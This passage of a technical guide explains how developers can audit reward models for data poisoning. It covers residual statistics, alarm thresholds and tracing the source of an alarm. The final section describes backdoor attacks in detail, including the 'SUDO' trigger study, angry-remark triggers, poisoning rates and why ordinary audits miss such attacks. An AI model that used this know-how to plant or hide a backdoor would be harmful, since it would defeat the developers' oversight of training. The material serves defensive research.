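Suppose an audit set has 10,000 responses whose residuals follow a bell curve centered on zero. On average, about 0.3 of them would be more than 4 standard deviations above zero by chance. Now suppose twenty of the responses praise one brand, and poisoning raises their residuals by 6 standard deviations. On average, about 19.5 of the twenty would then be above the same threshold, so nearly every response at the top of the ranking would mention the brand.

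With a smaller shift, few of the twenty reach the top individually, but their average can still be unusually high. The average of twenty independent residuals has a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations (1/√20).

| Shift in the brand's residuals | Brand responses expected above 4 | Brand's average, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
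| 1 | 0.03 | 4.5 |

Someone who reads only the top of the ranking would probably miss a shift of 2. To catch it, the checker can extract every name in the audit set and compute the average residual for each. With 5,000 names, the threshold for flagging an average must be about 4.3 standard errors above zero to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%. A shift of 1 would barely exceed that threshold. This calculation assumes the residuals are independent, but responses about the same brand often share a topic or style, so real averages vary more.

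### Overlap between the two models' top responses

Ordinary correlation, like Kendall's tau, changes little under this kind of poisoning. In the example, a correlation of 0.950 between the two models' scores would fall to about 0.947 after poisoning. Correlation summarises all 10,000 responses, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the ones with the highest scores.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer a reward function from a finished policy's behaviour and compare it with the reward model that trained the policy. Their "Agreement@Top-10%" is the overlap between the responses that each model ranks in its top tenth. It ranged from 88.9% to 93.2% across five reward models. A checker can compute the same overlap between the candidate and the reference.

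It is hard to say what overlap is normal. If both models' scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 gives an overlap of about 56%, 0.9 gives 69%, 0.95 gives 78% and 0.99 gives 90%. Beigi and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.885, which would give about 66%, but their overlap averaged 91%. The overlap evidently also depends on the responses and the shape of the score distributions, so their figures can't serve as a standard for other audit sets.

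The top tenth is also too broad to reveal narrow poisoning. In an audit set of 10,000 it contains 1,000 responses, so twenty planted ones can change the overlap by at most 2 percentage points, compared with up to 20 points in the top 1%. But in the example only about six of the twenty would reach the top 1%, because many began with ordinary scores, so residuals are better for finding planted content. The tail comparison is more useful for judging urgency, since reinforcement learning is most likely to teach the policy to imitate responses that have newly entered the candidate's top 1%.

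### False alarms

Real residuals often have heavier tails than a bell curve. If they followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, about 18 of 10,000 would exceed 4 standard deviations by chance, almost as many as the brand contributes in the example. The number of extreme residuals is therefore weak evidence, and the more important check is whether they share something. If 20 of the 10,000 responses mention a brand, we would expect only 0.04 of them among 18 random outliers.

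The choice of text affects the tails of the score distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model but had heavier tails than a normal distribution on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. These results are for scores rather than residuals, but they suggest building the audit set from text that a policy would plausibly write.

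Length and formatting are frequent harmless causes of large residuals. The checker can add such features to the prediction:

candidate's score ≈ b × reference's score + c × length + d × number of list items

All the quantities are centred within each prompt. The new residuals then show what these features leave unexplained. The coefficients c and d also need checking. A large c may come from an attack that targets length, or from artefacts in ordinary training data, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links to such biases.

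Adding features such as length can also remove part of the signal. The planted replies in HH-RLHF tended to be longer than the originals because mentioning the target took extra words. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for editing reward models, isolates the effect of length more carefully by scoring longer and shorter rewrites of responses.

Unfamiliar text causes large residuals because reward models often judge it badly, each in its own way. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify text that lies far from a model's training data. Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted a simple detector called the energy score to preference pairs:

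energy = −log(e^(first response's score) + e^(second response's score))

Lower energy is supposed to mean more familiar text. In tests that inserted, deleted or replaced random words, the detector recognised altered responses more easily than altered prompts. It has a flaw for poisoning checks, because the energy depends only on the reward. A bonus for a company's name lowers the energy and makes the planted text look more familiar. The arbitrary constant for each prompt also changes the energy. A checker who uses this detector should at least compute the energy from the reference's scores.

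Other detectors avoid this circularity. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the reward model's internal representation of a response lies from its representations of the starting policy's responses. It converts the distance to a p-value and flags responses below 0.01, which would flag about 100 of 10,000 ordinary responses by chance. The method needs a specially trained reward model and access to its internals. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead trains a separate network on typical responses and treats a large prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar text.

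No detector is reliable enough to use alone. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), increasing one training setting brought a policy's responses closer to the reward model's training data, yet the uncertainty of an ensemble of reward models rose. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and the best one varied from case to case.

The checker should therefore use these detectors to sort the top residuals, without deleting any, and first examine fluent, ordinary text with a huge residual. The planted replies in Best-of-Venom were this kind of text. They were so close to the originals in wording and meaning that the researchers doubted anomaly filters or clustering would find them. Gibberish can be checked later, though a policy might still learn to produce it.

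Once a group looks suspicious, editing the text can show whether the shared content causes the high scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for biases in reward models, keeps an explanation only if edits in both directions change the score as predicted. The checker can replace a suspected brand's name with a competitor's in otherwise identical text and score both versions with the candidate and reference models. If the suspected name raises only the candidate's score, length, topic and style can't explain the difference. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used such swaps to test language models for a planted preference between two names.

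### Making sure the audit set contains the content

If a brand appears in one response in 20,000, the chance that an audit set of 10,000 contains it at all is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 39%

A 95% chance of at least one mention requires about 60,000 responses. One mention is rarely enough to show a pattern, though, and a 95% chance of at least five requires about 183,000. Adding untargeted responses to the audit set is therefore an inefficient way to find rare content.

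Sampling from the starting policy is more efficient, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy produces. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, every attack succeeded when the starting language model produced the wanted mentions in more than 5.3% of its samples. At that rate, 100 samples have a 99.6% chance of containing at least one. The checker needs to sample from the actual starting policy, because the instruction examples used to train it may also contain planted text, as they did in that study. Content too rare to matter in three rounds of selection could still spread in a longer run.

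The checker can write test sentences for names that ordinary samples would almost never contain. Christian and colleagues scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary, and a similar scan could insert 10,000 names of companies and people into the same five sentences, giving 50,000 responses to score. Common words tended to score higher in most of their ten models, so it makes sense to include word frequency in the prediction. Such a scan won't find a planted theme that has no fixed name.

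Training a policy to search for disagreement, as Bukharin and colleagues did, covers a wider range of text but takes far more compute. Each search took about 192 GPU-hours, as much as an ordinary policy training run in the same study. They also suspected that the responses it found were not very diverse. Such a search would probably find high scores for gibberish long before it found unusually high scores for one soft drink.

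The preference data is usually the best place to look for planted content. A random sample of 10,000 pairs from the poisoned HH-RLHF dataset would contain about 436 of the 2,000 planted pairs. Scoring both responses in all of the roughly 46,000 pairs would include all the planted ones, and would take about 183,000 scoring passes with two models. The residuals don't use the preference labels, which may be false. Many prompts in such data have only two responses, so centring would split a bonus between them. Adding a few of the policy's own responses to each prompt reduces this problem.

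One serious disadvantage of training text is that chosen responses tend to have positive residuals even in clean data. The candidate was trained to score each chosen response above its rejected one, and the reference may never have been trained on these pairs. The checker can allow for this by comparing chosen responses only with other chosen responses.

A more thorough remedy is to split the data at random, train a reward model on each half, and have each model score the half it didn't see. Memorised pairs then no longer affect the scores, but a preference for a brand remains because both halves contain examples of it. Best-of-Venom suggests that this preference would stay strong. Halving the number of planted pairs in HH-RLHF reduced the share of comparisons in which the poisoned models preferred the planted reply only from 87.8% to 86.2%.

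## Setting alarm thresholds and tracing the cause of an alarm

Each check produces numbers, such as a distance between two histograms, a fall in accuracy or an average residual. A developer needs to know how large these numbers get on unpoisoned data, and what to do when one of them is larger than that.

### Clean reward models also disagree

Clean training runs differ from one another because the layer that produces the score starts from random weights and training uses the preference pairs in random order. A larger audit set does not reduce this variation.

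For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, then turned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant dialogue.

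A checker can set a fairly tight threshold for accuracy but needs a much looser one for the overlap between top-ranked responses. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more closely than those that did not, so retraining from a single base model gives too narrow a range of normal variation for judging a candidate with a new base.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) also found disagreement among scorers in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, where they trained ten scorers on about 50,000 preference pairs. The scores for the same response typically had a variance above 3. The margins also varied widely, so a different constant for each prompt can't explain the disagreement. However, the scorers were separate output layers on one frozen model, trained for about 2,000 steps at a very low learning rate, so some of the disagreement may come from their random starting weights.

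Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with the same base, data, learning rate and number of epochs. The models in one pair averaged 72.9 and 71.9 on RewardBench 2, and those in the other averaged 60.0 and 59.1.

Some training runs deviate much more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test whose sampling error was ±3.4 points. The result invalidated five conclusions they had drawn from single runs. The first and third scores show how misleading a threshold could be if it came from two runs that happened to agree, although this was not a reward model.

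The spread can also differ from slice to slice, so each slice needs its own threshold. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for physical reasoning, reports two runs of a preference-trained language model that scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions with four events but both scored 14.5% on questions with six. Two runs with another training method had the same overall score but differed by 2 points on the four-event questions. Safety needs particular care because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that the seed of a harmless fine-tuning run can change how harmful a model is overall.

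Some of the apparent variation between training seeds is measurement noise. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), two evaluations of the same checkpoint disagreed over which problems met a difficulty threshold about 81% as much as evaluations of different training seeds did. Most of that noise came from sampling a limited number of answers. A reward model that scores stored text adds almost no such noise, which is another reason to save the audit responses instead of generating new ones for each model.

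### Measuring the clean retraining spread

1. Train several reward models on trusted data with the candidate's base model and settings, changing only the seed.
2. Use one of them as the reference checkpoint, and score the audit set with all of them.
3. Compute every statistic between the reference and each of the other clean models, exactly as for the candidate.
4. Set each alarm at a high quantile of the results.

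Every model scores the same items, so the spread already includes the effect of which items were chosen. The checker doesn't need to add a separate sampling error.

The number of clean models limits how strict the alarm can be. If the candidate differs from the clean models only in its seed, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by distance from the reference. With n clean models besides the reference, the chance that the candidate is furthest away is 1/(n + 1).

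If the statistic follows a bell curve, the checker can instead set the alarm a certain number of standard deviations from the clean models' average. The last column below gives the distance that a clean candidate would exceed 5% of the time, counting both directions.

| Clean models besides the reference | Chance that a clean candidate is furthest away | 5% threshold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
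| 3 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 17% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.4 |
| 19 | 5% | 2.2 |

The threshold is so wide with three models because three results give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points across their three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four GPUs to train one reward model with 2 billion parameters. Nineteen such runs would take about 3,900 GPU-hours. They trained ten output layers in only seven more hours, but this shortcut leaves out variation in the rest of the model. By the *Range-GRPO* timings given earlier, six clean retrainings would take about as much compute as one policy run. Developers can reuse the clean models until they change the base model or the training recipe.

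Five clean models and the bell-curve threshold are a reasonable start, but the measured spread covers only randomness in training. New, unpoisoned data will also shift the candidate's scores, so if the candidate exceeds the threshold, something other than the random seed probably changed.

### Testing many slices at once

A clean model has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a checker tests RewardBench's 23 subsets at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

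1 − 0.95^23 ≈ 69%

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when slices overlap.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the kth a limit of k × 0.05 / (number of tests). The checker finds the last p-value within its limit, then flags that p-value's slice and the slices of all p-values before it in the list. In this constructed example with eight slices, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

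| Slice | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Flag | Flag |
| Long responses | 0.008 | 0.0125 | – | Flag |
| Chat | 0.020 | 0.01875 | – | Flag |
| Medicine | 0.022 | 0.025 | – | Flag |
| Code | 0.041 | 0.03125 | – | – |
| Maths | 0.21 | 0.0375 | – | – |
| German | 0.48 | 0.04375 | – | – |
| Factuality | 0.76 | 0.05 | – | – |

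Chat exceeds its limit, but the procedure still flags it because medicine, which is lower on the list, is within its own limit. Without any correction, the checker would also have flagged code.

Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms, if the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together. It is better for choosing which slices to investigate, while Bonferroni is better for deciding whether to halt a release.

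Neither correction works well with p-values that come from ranking the candidate among a few clean models. With n clean models, no such p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Bonferroni over 23 subsets requires a p-value of 0.0022, which would take 459 clean models. Far fewer are needed if we divide each subset's change by its standard error and record only the largest result for each model. Nineteen clean models are then enough for a 5% false alarm rate across all the subsets together, however much they overlap.

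### Reward Auditor

Reward Auditor, by Zang and colleagues, is the most complete published procedure for testing reward models. For each preference pair, it first computes the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response is better, both before and after a change to the text such as added typos. It then subtracts the second probability from the first to get the loss of confidence on that pair.

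A paired permutation test then asks whether the average loss could be due to chance. If the change in the text had no effect, the "before" and "after" values would be interchangeable, so each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens c times in B trials:

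p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both numbers keeps p above zero and makes the test slightly cautious.

For example, suppose six pairs lose 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, −0.02, 0.12 and 0.03 in confidence, an average of 0.06. These six numbers have 64 possible combinations of signs. Only two give an average of at least 0.06, the observed combination and the one with all six positive. The exact p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03.

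The second measure is the paired effect size, here the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. It is about 1.2 in the example. A model fails only if the loss is both significant and larger than a tolerance. Reward Auditor applies this tolerance to the effect size.

The procedure covers ten scenarios. Five alter the prompt by adding emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, or typing errors. The other five alter the responses by substituting synonyms, increasing length, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or combining translation with greater length and formatting.

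To correct for ten tests, Zang and colleagues adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to the two groups. They estimate the probability that each test has no real effect, then divide the test's usual p-value limit by that probability. For the third-smallest p-value among ten tests, for example, the usual limit is 0.015. If the estimated probability is one half, the limit rises to 0.03. Tests in a group with many real effects therefore need less evidence.

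In an audit of 26 public reward models, translating the responses in chat pairs from RM-Bench significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Emphasis marks in the prompt affected only two. Four models showed no significant loss of confidence in any scenario. Models were generally much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety.

The researchers also tested whether these weaknesses matter in reinforcement learning. They used each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train two policies, one on ordinary text and one on altered text. GPT-5 preferred the policy trained on altered text less often when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate the correlation, so the link is probably weaker among typical models.

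### Adapting the test to two reward models

Zang and colleagues did not test for poisoning with Reward Auditor, which compares one model's confidence on two versions of a text. A poisoning check needs to compare two models on the same text, so the difference for each pair becomes the reference model's confidence minus the candidate's. Slices replace the ten scenarios, and three other parts also need to change.

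The checker should put the two models' margins on a common scale before converting them to probabilities. If all the candidate's margins are 20% larger, its confidence on a pair whose margin was 1.5 rises from 82% to 86%. The test would show a significant difference even though both models rank every pair the same way. Probabilities also hide changes near the top of the scale. A fall in the margin from 6 to 4 lowers confidence only from 99.8% to 98.2%, so it is worth running the test on the margins too.

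The test should also look for changes in both directions, because poisoning can raise confidence in some slices.

The most important change is to base the tolerance on how much clean retrainings vary. The checker can compute the effect size between the reference and each clean retraining, then set the tolerance at a high quantile of those values.

The original design can still provide a significance test for the name-swapping check described earlier if the checker adds the suspected name to the rejected responses and uses the edited responses as the altered text.

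### How often an alarm means poisoning

Even a good check gives mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose a check flags 80% of poisoned reward models and 5% of clean ones, and one model in a hundred is poisoned. Among 1,000 models, the 10 poisoned ones would cause 8 alarms and the 990 clean ones about 50, so only about 14% of the alarms would come from poisoned models.

| Share of candidates that are poisoned | Alarms that mean poisoning, with 5% false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
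|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 7.4% |

If the checker tested 23 subsets without any correction, 69% of clean models would raise an alarm. If one model in a hundred were poisoned, only 1.4% of alarms would come from poisoned models, even if the check caught every attack. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned reward models, so these percentages are illustrations, but they show why the first response to an alarm should be to look for an ordinary explanation.

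### Harmless causes

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to tell it from poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| New data mix | Whole domains rise or fall | Retrain without the new source, then relabel a sample of its pairs |
| New base model or settings | The shift appears even with the old data | Train on the old data with the new base or settings |
| Noisy labels | Margins shrink, and mistakes go in both directions | Relabel a sample and count the mistakes in each direction |
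| Contaminated audit set | Results improve only on items the model has seen | Repeat the test with new, private prompts |

Ordinary data can change results as much as an attack can. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on two public preference datasets, separately and together. Leaving out the smaller dataset, from Skywork, lowered accuracy on Focus from 88.9% to 71.3% and on Safety from 89.8% to 81.1%. Leaving out the larger one lowered accuracy on Factuality from 73.3% to 62.9%. Each figure comes from the best of several runs, so the differences partly reflect tuning.

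The base model can matter just as much. With both datasets combined, their best reward model built on Llama 8B Instruct scored 61.7% on Math and 89.6% on Safety, while the one built on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 71.6% and 79.8%. They also found that a reward model slightly favours text written by its own base model or that model's relatives. When the base model changes, a checker should therefore group large residuals by the model that wrote each response.

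A second training epoch can be enough to set off an alarm. When the same researchers trained a Qwen-based reward model for two epochs instead of one, its Safety accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.4%, while its average score hardly changed. That drop is slightly larger than the one SAFER caused in the 1B model by flipping 0.5% of the labels, although the two experiments used different benchmarks.

Contamination means that the training data contains audit items or close copies of them. It usually makes the candidate look better. But if only the reference was trained on the items, an unpoisoned candidate will seem to have become worse. To avoid contamination, RewardBench 2 used mostly previously unpublished prompts, but anyone can now train on them.

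### How noisy labels distort scores

Random mistakes shrink margins, but real annotators don't make mistakes at random. They disagree more about whether an answer is kind enough than about whether it gives the right date. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this uneven noise in labels that call a single response good or bad, as when a user clicks "like", instead of in preference pairs.

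Let μ be the chance that a good response gets a bad label and ν the chance that a bad response gets a good one. Both can differ for every response. If the true probability of "good" is p, the labels follow:

observed probability = (1 − μ − ν) × p + ν

A model that fits the labels perfectly learns the observed probability. Suppose response A has a true probability of 0.85 and response B has 0.95. Labels are wrong in both directions 10% of the time for A and 30% of the time for B, which is harder to judge. The observed probabilities are then 0.78 for A and 0.68 for B. The model therefore scores A higher, even though nobody poisoned the data. If the noise rates were equal and below one half, B would still score higher.

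CleanRM estimates μ and ν for each response by comparing the noisy data with a small set of trusted labels. It then corrects the training loss so that, if the estimates are right, the noise cancels out on average. Pan and colleagues tested it with simulated noise on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean. The results below are R² values, where 1 means predicting the clean labels perfectly and 0 means doing no better than always predicting their average.

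| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with a single noise rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The gap between the last two rows shows that the unevenness of the noise matters. The comparison does not include a model trained entirely on clean labels, so the low scores in the first row may be partly due to other causes.

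Uneven noise can damage one slice of the data and spare the rest, as a targeted attack does. The direction of the mistakes helps to distinguish noise from an attack. Suppose trusted staff relabel a sample of pairs about a company and find 40 false labels, 34 of which favour the company. If mistakes were equally likely to favour or disfavour it, the chance of 34 or more favouring it would be about 4 in a million. Random noise is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the annotators might still share an honest bias.

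### After an alarm

The checker should first repeat the test on fresh items from the same slice. The first test probably overestimated the change, because the checker singled out that slice for having the largest change among many. The repeat test can reveal whether the result was due to the choice of prompts, but it can't rule out chance variation in training, because a candidate with an unusual seed will look unusual on the new items too.

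The next step is to retrain the candidate on the same data with a new seed. Any poisoned pairs would still be in the data, so their effect should return. If the shift disappears, the seed probably caused it. The developer should decide in advance how many retrainings to allow, because repeating them until one passes would eventually let a poisoned model through by luck.

If the shift returns, the developer can retrain without each data source in turn. Removing a source also leaves less data, and Malik and colleagues found that using only part of their datasets made reward models worse. For a fair comparison, the developer can train another model with the same number of pairs removed at random. With many sources, it is faster to leave out half of the remaining suspected sources in each round. If exactly one of 16 sources is responsible, this takes four rounds.

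The clean retraining spread shows how many models each comparison needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for a 90% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level:

models with the source, and as many without it ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the change to detect. If σ is 2 points, detecting a 10-point change takes one model on each side, and detecting a 5-point change takes four. The formula treats σ as known, so it underestimates the number of models needed when σ comes from only a few runs.

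If the shift disappears when one source is removed, someone has to read that source's pairs to judge whether the cause was deliberate. It is best to start with pairs where only the candidate agrees with the supplied label. Staff should relabel these without seeing the original labels, then look for repeated wording, a shared theme, or a group of accounts that submitted similar pairs on the same day. Checking a random sample also helps. If 5% of a source's pairs are planted, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

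If the shift persists no matter which single source is removed, the base model or the training settings may be responsible, or the attacker may have used more than one source. Training on trusted data with the new base model and settings distinguishes between these explanations.

The developer does not need proof of an attack before acting. Dropping a source makes sense when:

probability of poisoning × cost of a poisoned policy > cost of dropping the source

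If a poisoned policy would do 50 times as much harm as losing the source, dropping the source is worthwhile whenever the probability of poisoning is above 2%. The probability in the earlier example was 14%, so dropping the source would be worthwhile there even though most such alarms are false.

A candidate can be unfit to use even when the alarm has an innocent cause. Pan and colleagues trained policies with reward models that had learned from noisy safety labels. A Qwen policy's safety score on HarmBench was 0.665 when its reward model was trained the ordinary way, and 0.794 when CleanRM had corrected for the noise. If relabelling shows that a source is careless rather than malicious, the developer should still correct its labels or leave it out before reinforcement learning. If the alarm came from a change the developer intended, such as a new base model, and the relabelled pairs look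 sound, training can go ahead.

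## Poisoning that these checks miss

When poisoning depends on a trigger that the audit set doesn't contain, the checks can detect it only through its side effects on the scores of ordinary text, and successful attacks have few such side effects.

### Why ordinary text shows so little

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) gives a short proof of the basic argument for programs that classify molecules, and the same reasoning works for reward models. Imagine a perfectly selective attack, where the poisoned model gives exactly the clean model's score whenever the trigger is absent. The two models can then disagree only on items that contain the trigger, so:

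fall in accuracy on the audit set ≤ share of audit pairs that contain the trigger

If that share is zero, the two models' histograms, slice results and residuals are identical. Adding more trigger-free text doesn't help.

Real attacks are less selective, because planted pairs change parameters that the model also uses for ordinary text. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that a larger share of poisoned data does more harm to performance on clean inputs. The harm is smallest when the trigger moves inputs far from the clean data, in the direction where clean data becomes rare fastest. An odd word at the end of a prompt is probably a trigger of this kind.

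*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, in simple models, one planted example can install a backdoor without significantly harming performance on the ordinary task. If k of n examples are planted, the model's error on clean data is at most its error on the poisoned mix multiplied by 1/(1 − k/n), a factor of about 1.05 when 5% of the examples are planted.

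### The "SUDO" experiment

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested reward models based on Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They poisoned between 0.5% (212 pairs) and 10% of about 42,500 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF by adding the trigger "SUDO" to the prompt and swapping the labels. They then measured how often each reward model scored the safer response higher on about 2,200 ordinary test pairs, and again with the trigger added to every prompt.

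| Pairs poisoned | 7B, ordinary | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs lowered accuracy when the trigger was present from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. At 10% poisoning, both models scored the harmful response higher in more than 70% of pairs.

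On ordinary pairs, every poisoned model's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of that of the clean model of the same size. An unpaired comparison on 2,200 pairs needs a difference of about 2.6 points to reach significance at the 5% level, so comparing accuracy on a safety slice would have missed all twelve poisoned models. The six poisoned 7B models were slightly more accurate than the clean one.

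With the trigger in the prompts, about 18 pairs would have been enough to reach the threshold, because the 7B model's accuracy fell by 30.8 points at the lowest poisoning rate. But the checker would have to know to measure accuracy on those 18 pairs separately. Mixed into an audit set of 10,000, they would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

Rando and Tramèr also plotted each pair's margin without the trigger against its margin with the trigger. In clean models, the two margins had a strong positive correlation. As poisoning increased, the correlation became increasingly negative, and the trigger reversed the order of pairs that the model had ranked confidently without it. A margin histogram made from triggered prompts would therefore have shown most of the distribution moving below zero. For the 7B model, the KS distance from the clean model would have been at least 0.31 at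 0.5% poisoning and at least 0.46 at 10%.

A histogram of prompt-centred scores could look normal even when the trigger is present. Suppose a prompt has two responses with a margin of 1.5, so their centred scores are +0.75 and −0.75. If poisoning reverses the margin exactly, the responses swap scores and the histogram stays the same. To detect the reversal, the checker needs either labels or the two models' paired scores for each response, which would be negatively correlated.

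The accuracy figures don't rule out small changes in the margins of ordinary pairs. Rando and Tramèr normalised the margins before plotting them, so the plots can't show whether those margins shrank.

### Searching for the trigger

Guessing the trigger is difficult because almost anything can serve as one. Rando and Tramèr tried six others, including a dollar sign and a row of question marks, and all worked about as well. Adding every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 to the same 20 prompts, each with two responses, would take about 5.1 million scoring passes, 256 times as many as auditing 10,000 responses with two models. This search would still miss many longer triggers, and there are about 16 billion possible combinations of two tokens.

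A model's weights can help identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a suspect language model's weights with those of the model it started from, using a few clean fine-tuned models to establish which changes are normal. This method identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two language models of about 360 million parameters each. A checker could add the suggested word to audit prompts and see whether the margins reverse. However, the paper did not test reward models, and its results don't extend to models much larger than a billion parameters.

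*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a classifier that detects triggered pairs from features inside the reward model. It has to be trained on examples of such pairs, so it is of little use to a checker who doesn't have any.

### Side effects that researchers have measured

Most measurements of side effects come from finished language models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured how often poisoned models showed the planted behaviour on 100 prompts without the trigger. The rate was at most 4% in 11 of 12 settings and 18% in the other. The paper attributes the higher rate to the model's existing tendency to answer harmful prompts.

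In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained six language models to give harmful answers when a violent request came with an angry remark. They poisoned either 1% or 10% of the preference data and chose the trigger in five different ways. In 29 of the 30 comparisons, the models trained with 10% poisoned data gave harmful answers slightly more often to inputs that should have been unaffected. The average increase was 3.2 percentage points.

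Each rate came from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of these differences are weak evidence individually, but nearly all are in the same direction. A quarter of the prompts were harmless requests with a trigger attached, so some of the increase may not have come from trigger-free text. These models were trained with direct preference optimisation. In four comparisons using PPO, the average increase was only 1.1 points.

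*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training a model to behave harmfully after a trigger can make its other behaviour worse. Poisoning may therefore have visible side effects, particularly when it is heavy, but a developer can't count on them. Careless labels or a different random seed could also easily lower the score on a safety slice by a few points.

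### Triggers made of ordinary language

The backdoor in *GREAT* responds to many different angry remarks. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate more than 5,000 of them, poisoned the training data with a representative selection, and tested the resulting models on remarks that were not in that data. With PPO and 1% poisoning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of violent requests that came with an unfamiliar angry remark. A model poisoned with "SUDO" did so for 43.7% of such requests, so the planted anger explains only part of the 65.5%.

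Slicing by tone could expose this kind of attack, but only if the checker combines tone with topic. In the constructed example below, 5% of the prompts in an audit set are angry, 4% are about violence, and the two properties are independent. Poisoning lowers accuracy by 31 points on prompts that are both angry and about violence.

| Slice | Pairs | Expected fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
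| Whole audit set | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| Angry prompts | 500 | 1.2 |
| Violent prompts | 400 | 1.6 |
| Angry and violent prompts | 20 | 31 |

The damage is obvious only in the last slice, which has barely enough pairs to measure it. The checker can enlarge that slice by adding angry remarks to existing safety prompts. These remarks don't have to match the attacker's, because the backdoor also worked with unfamiliar remarks and on new topics. This generalization makes the attack more useful than one triggered by a fixed word, but also easier to find. The checker should compare the results with the reference checkpoint's, since a clean reward model may also score responses differently when the user is angry.

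A systematic version could combine 20 tones with 20 topics and test 100 pairs for each of the 400 combinations. Scoring them with two models would take 160,000 passes. A 31-point fall in one combination would be about 4.6 standard errors, above the Bonferroni threshold of about 3.8 for 400 tests. No published study appears to have tried this on poisoned reward models. Dutta and colleagues measured only the finished policies, although they recommend analysing subpopulations of the data.

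Their other results suggest that general-purpose defences are a poor substitute. The most effective of the six they tried lowered the attack's success rate with unfamiliar remarks only from 75.8% to 53.2%. GPT-5.2 was better at picking out poisoned training examples when they told it to look for angry triggers, so a checker who doesn't think of anger would have a much harder task.

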